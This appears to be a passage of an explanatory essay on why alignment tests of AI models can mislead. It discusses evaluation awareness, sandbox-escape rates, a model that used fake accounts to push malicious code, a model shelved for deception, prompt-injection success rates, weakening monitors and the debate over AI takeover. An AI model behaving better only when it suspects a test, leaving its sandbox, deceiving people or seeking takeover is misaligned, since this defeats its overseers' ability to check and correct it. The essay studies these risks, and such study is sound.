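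A made-up example shows how much this can mislead testers. Suppose an AI misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. It suspects a test in 96% of tests but in only half of its real tasks. It therefore misbehaves in 0.04% of tests and 0.5% of real tasks. A thousand tests have a 67% chance of finding no misbehavior, and the testers would then conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of misbehavior is below 0.3%.

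### What testers found in Claude Mythos 5.2

The 96% in that example comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The other figures in the example are invented, and the result depends on them. If the model is just as suspicious in ordinary use, its suspicion wouldn't make the tests unrepresentative. The model could also consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it.

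Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2, but with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as "low".

One of its tests used a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that the testers had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5. The difference from Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much, but the fall from Mythos 5 is large. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models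 that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. If each run had a 9 in 43 chance of going wrong, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 10% chance of seeing none of this behaviour.

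Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Newer models may be better trained, or they may more often detect that they are being tested. Either could also explain the fall from 39% to about 3% in the sandbox. If the cause is better training, developers can correct a serious fault within months, but if it is test detection, some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

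Anthropic has tried to measure this awareness from the model's internal activity. In an automated audit, an AI investigator examined that activity, and a judge scored how strongly the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes behaviour.

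Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse, so the direction of the effect matters. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a real company because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Developers could learn more by running the same scenario many times and comparing the model's behavior when it suspects a test with its behavior when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, though, very few runs without suspicion are left to compare.

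Anthropic's rating for its models was "very low" until incidents in cybersecurity tests in 2026 made the company less certain, and it raised the rating to "low". It kept that rating for Mythos 5.2, even though the newer model did much better in the sandbox. That seems right, given the doubt about why it did better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the rating but described such judgements as "vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides how it feels about them. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions.

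### The model that OpenAI shelved

Tests can also stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

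So alignment tests can detect faults in a leading model, and a company will sometimes give up a product because of what they find. A misaligned model that hid its faults perfectly would have passed, so GPT-6.1 Astra either couldn't hide them or didn't try to. This result doesn't show how many faults the tests miss.

The company's response to a failure also matters. If developers keep adjusting and retesting a bad model, a version may eventually pass by luck. If each bad version has a 20% chance of passing, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will pass. Training against the test itself is riskier, since a model can learn to pass while keeping the fault. Testers can reduce both problems by keeping some tests secret and finding out what caused each failure. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but a later pass is good evidence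 only if the developers did more than adjust and retest.

### How a safety case fits together

Since no single test is enough, developers can combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case. They start with a claim such as "this model is safe enough for our engineers to use", divide it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. Readers can then see which claims the conclusion depends on most and challenge those.

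In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment across most situations. If a model does, the company thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

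If, for illustration, "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk from this source is at most 0.8%. Either better safeguards or better evidence that the hidden misalignment isn't there could halve that figure. But if the real chance of hidden misalignment is 20%, the risk could be as high as 8%.

Anthropic bases its judgement that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" on four arguments, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the details of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. It says each argument alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. But confidence in earlier models also came partly from tests, so a model that recognises tests could undermine two of the four arguments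 at once. The company lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

A computer can check every step of a proof, but people have to judge a safety case, so it matters who judges it. Three METR researchers wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) for Anthropic. They call their work "relatively lightweight" because they saw only the company's internal report and not the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. The report also contains a review by Claude, which is not an independent judge of its own safety.

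### Layers of safeguards

A safety case can also allow for a misaligned model, as long as something else prevents the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers layer safeguards. They train the model to behave well, add filters that block dangerous outputs, and monitor its use after release. The last layer is society's ability to withstand harm. The layers are usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice has holes but something gets through only where the holes line up.

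Suppose four layers each stop 90% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all four. But if 1% of dangerous actions can get past every layer for the same reason, about one in 100 succeeds, which is a hundred times as many. Using an AI to monitor another copy of itself could easily introduce this kind of shared weakness, since both may have the same blind spots.

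Layers also have to withstand repeated attempts by people and AI systems. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads, such as a web page. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past a leading model's defences about half the time. If attempts succeed independently, each has about a 7% chance, and at least one of a hundred attempts will almost always succeed. A filter that stops 93% of attacks therefore gives little protection against someone who keeps trying, though it is useful against a careless user. A misaligned AI could also keep trying, especially if its failed attempts go unnoticed.

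Developers increasingly use one AI to monitor another's actions and written reasoning and to stop it before it does harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A safety case that relies on a monitor may therefore need new evidence within months, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

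### How aviation became safe

People who think AI can become safe without proofs often point to aviation, because passengers board aircraft that nobody has proved safe. Airlines now have roughly one fatal accident in several million flights. For the worst equipment failures, regulators ask for a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour, which is too low to confirm by flying. Under the 3/n rule, that would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

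Engineers calculate the chance of a rare failure from the failure rates of individual parts. If an aircraft can fly as long as one of three control systems works, and each fails once in a thousand hours, the chance of all three failing in the same hour is one in a billion. This holds only if the failures are independent, so designers try to keep a single fire or leak from disabling all three systems. Engineers know how metal, wiring and hydraulics fail because they have seen many past failures.

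The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. In 1954, two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,300 and 900 flights, killing 56 people. Investigators put a complete fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until the cabin tore open from metal fatigue. In the manufacturer's earlier fatigue test, a cabin section had lasted more than 15,000 simulated flights. But engineers had previously put that section under much higher pressure, which made the metal around its openings more resistant to fatigue than the metal in a passenger aircraft. The test therefore didn't match real use and overestimated how long the cabin would last. Later designers knew about this flaw and could avoid it.

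AI developers are also learning from failures. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests, and Mythos 5's successors behave better in the sandbox. Other manufacturers could rely on the remedy for the Comet crashes because investigators had found the cause. But Anthropic and AISI don't yet agree on why the newer models improved, so developers can't be confident that the improvement will last in the next model, which may be very different.

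Aviation also took decades and many crashes to become safe, and after each crash the rest of the world could investigate. If an AI permanently disempowers or kills everyone, nobody will be able to use what went wrong to build a better one.

### The one-try argument

Yudkowsky and Soares make this the centre of their case, as Yudkowsky did in 2022 with his "first critical try". Their book describes the main difficulty of alignment as "navigating the gap between before and after" (quoted in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*), that is, before and after an AI becomes able to defeat humanity.

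The essay objects that this assumes a sharp threshold between the two. In the Sable story, for example, an AI develops its own aims during a single run. The book similarly treats AI helpers for alignment research as either too weak to do much good or too dangerous to use. If abilities grow gradually, there should be many systems in between.

One of those systems might also give people a warning. An AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects stronger AIs to replace it. A commenter on the essay accepted this but pointed out that an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a new situation. A general who gets one new soldier a day eventually has enough for a coup, and his loyalty when he had ten soldiers is poor evidence of what he will do then.

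William MacAskill thinks the book skips the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. He imagines people aligning each new system with help from the previous one, much as *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes. Work on each system should carry over to the next because the two would be similar. He also thinks a misaligned AI might be cautious enough to prefer a deal with people to a risky takeover. He isn't confident that any of this will succeed, and puts existential risk from AI between 1% and 10%.

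Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts more of the book's argument. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he expects the world to have changed by then. Researchers may have years of experience with powerful AI systems that misbehave, and may have help from those systems. To conclude that everyone will die, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that these changes won't be enough to prevent it, and Shlegeris thinks they say almost nothing about this in the book. He still believes developers are not on course to be justifiably confident that powerful AI is safe.

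Max Harms answers in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that research on weaker systems is useful but insufficient. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that people have only one chance to deflect it. Their existing spacecraft and expertise help, but if the mission fails, everyone dies. He writes that people might learn something from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but this wouldn't give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

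The asteroid example is a good answer to the claim that earlier practice gives people a second try, but it doesn't show that the one try will probably fail. Engineers sometimes succeed the first time with a new machine, as they did with the 1969 Moon landing, because they have tested most of its parts separately. MacAskill similarly replies that if earlier work helps, the book needs to justify its confidence that it won't help enough. Harms's reason is that the problem is very hard and civilisation is handling it badly. He thinks developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most of them change course.

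A commenter defending Clara Collier's review in the discussion of Harms's *Contra Collier on IABIED* suspected that the real disagreement was about whether gradual progress gives people more than one try. Part of that disagreement is about what counts as a try. Harms counts only attempts with an AI that could take over the world, so by his count people can fail only once. His critics also count attempts with slightly weaker systems. Both sides could agree that the final attempt is unique and still disagree about its chance of success.

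Developers need to know how well success in aligning weaker systems predicts success with one that could take over. If it predicts very well, aligning the more powerful system will mostly repeat earlier work, but if it is a poor predictor, practice on weaker systems will make people more confident without making them much safer.

Researchers can study part of this now. Before training a new model, developers could publish a forecast of how often it will deceive people or leave its sandbox, based only on what they know about older models, then check its accuracy. They could also check whether a model's behaviour changes when it gets real access and no longer suspects a test. Repeated success would support MacAskill and Shlegeris, particularly if each new model were much more capable than the last. Harms would be supported if each generation misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed.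 The results so far are mixed. One model had a 39% rate in the sandbox and its successors soon had rates of about 3%, but nobody is sure why.

Harms points out that an AI might have no use for thoughts of takeover until it could succeed, so the first system capable of takeover might also be the first to put much effort into scheming, though he doesn't claim to know that it will. Experiments on weaker systems can't completely rule this out, and there are too few model generations for statistics to help much. Thirty generations without a permanent loss of control would put the failure rate per generation below about 10%, and only if the step to an AI that can take over is like the thirty before it.
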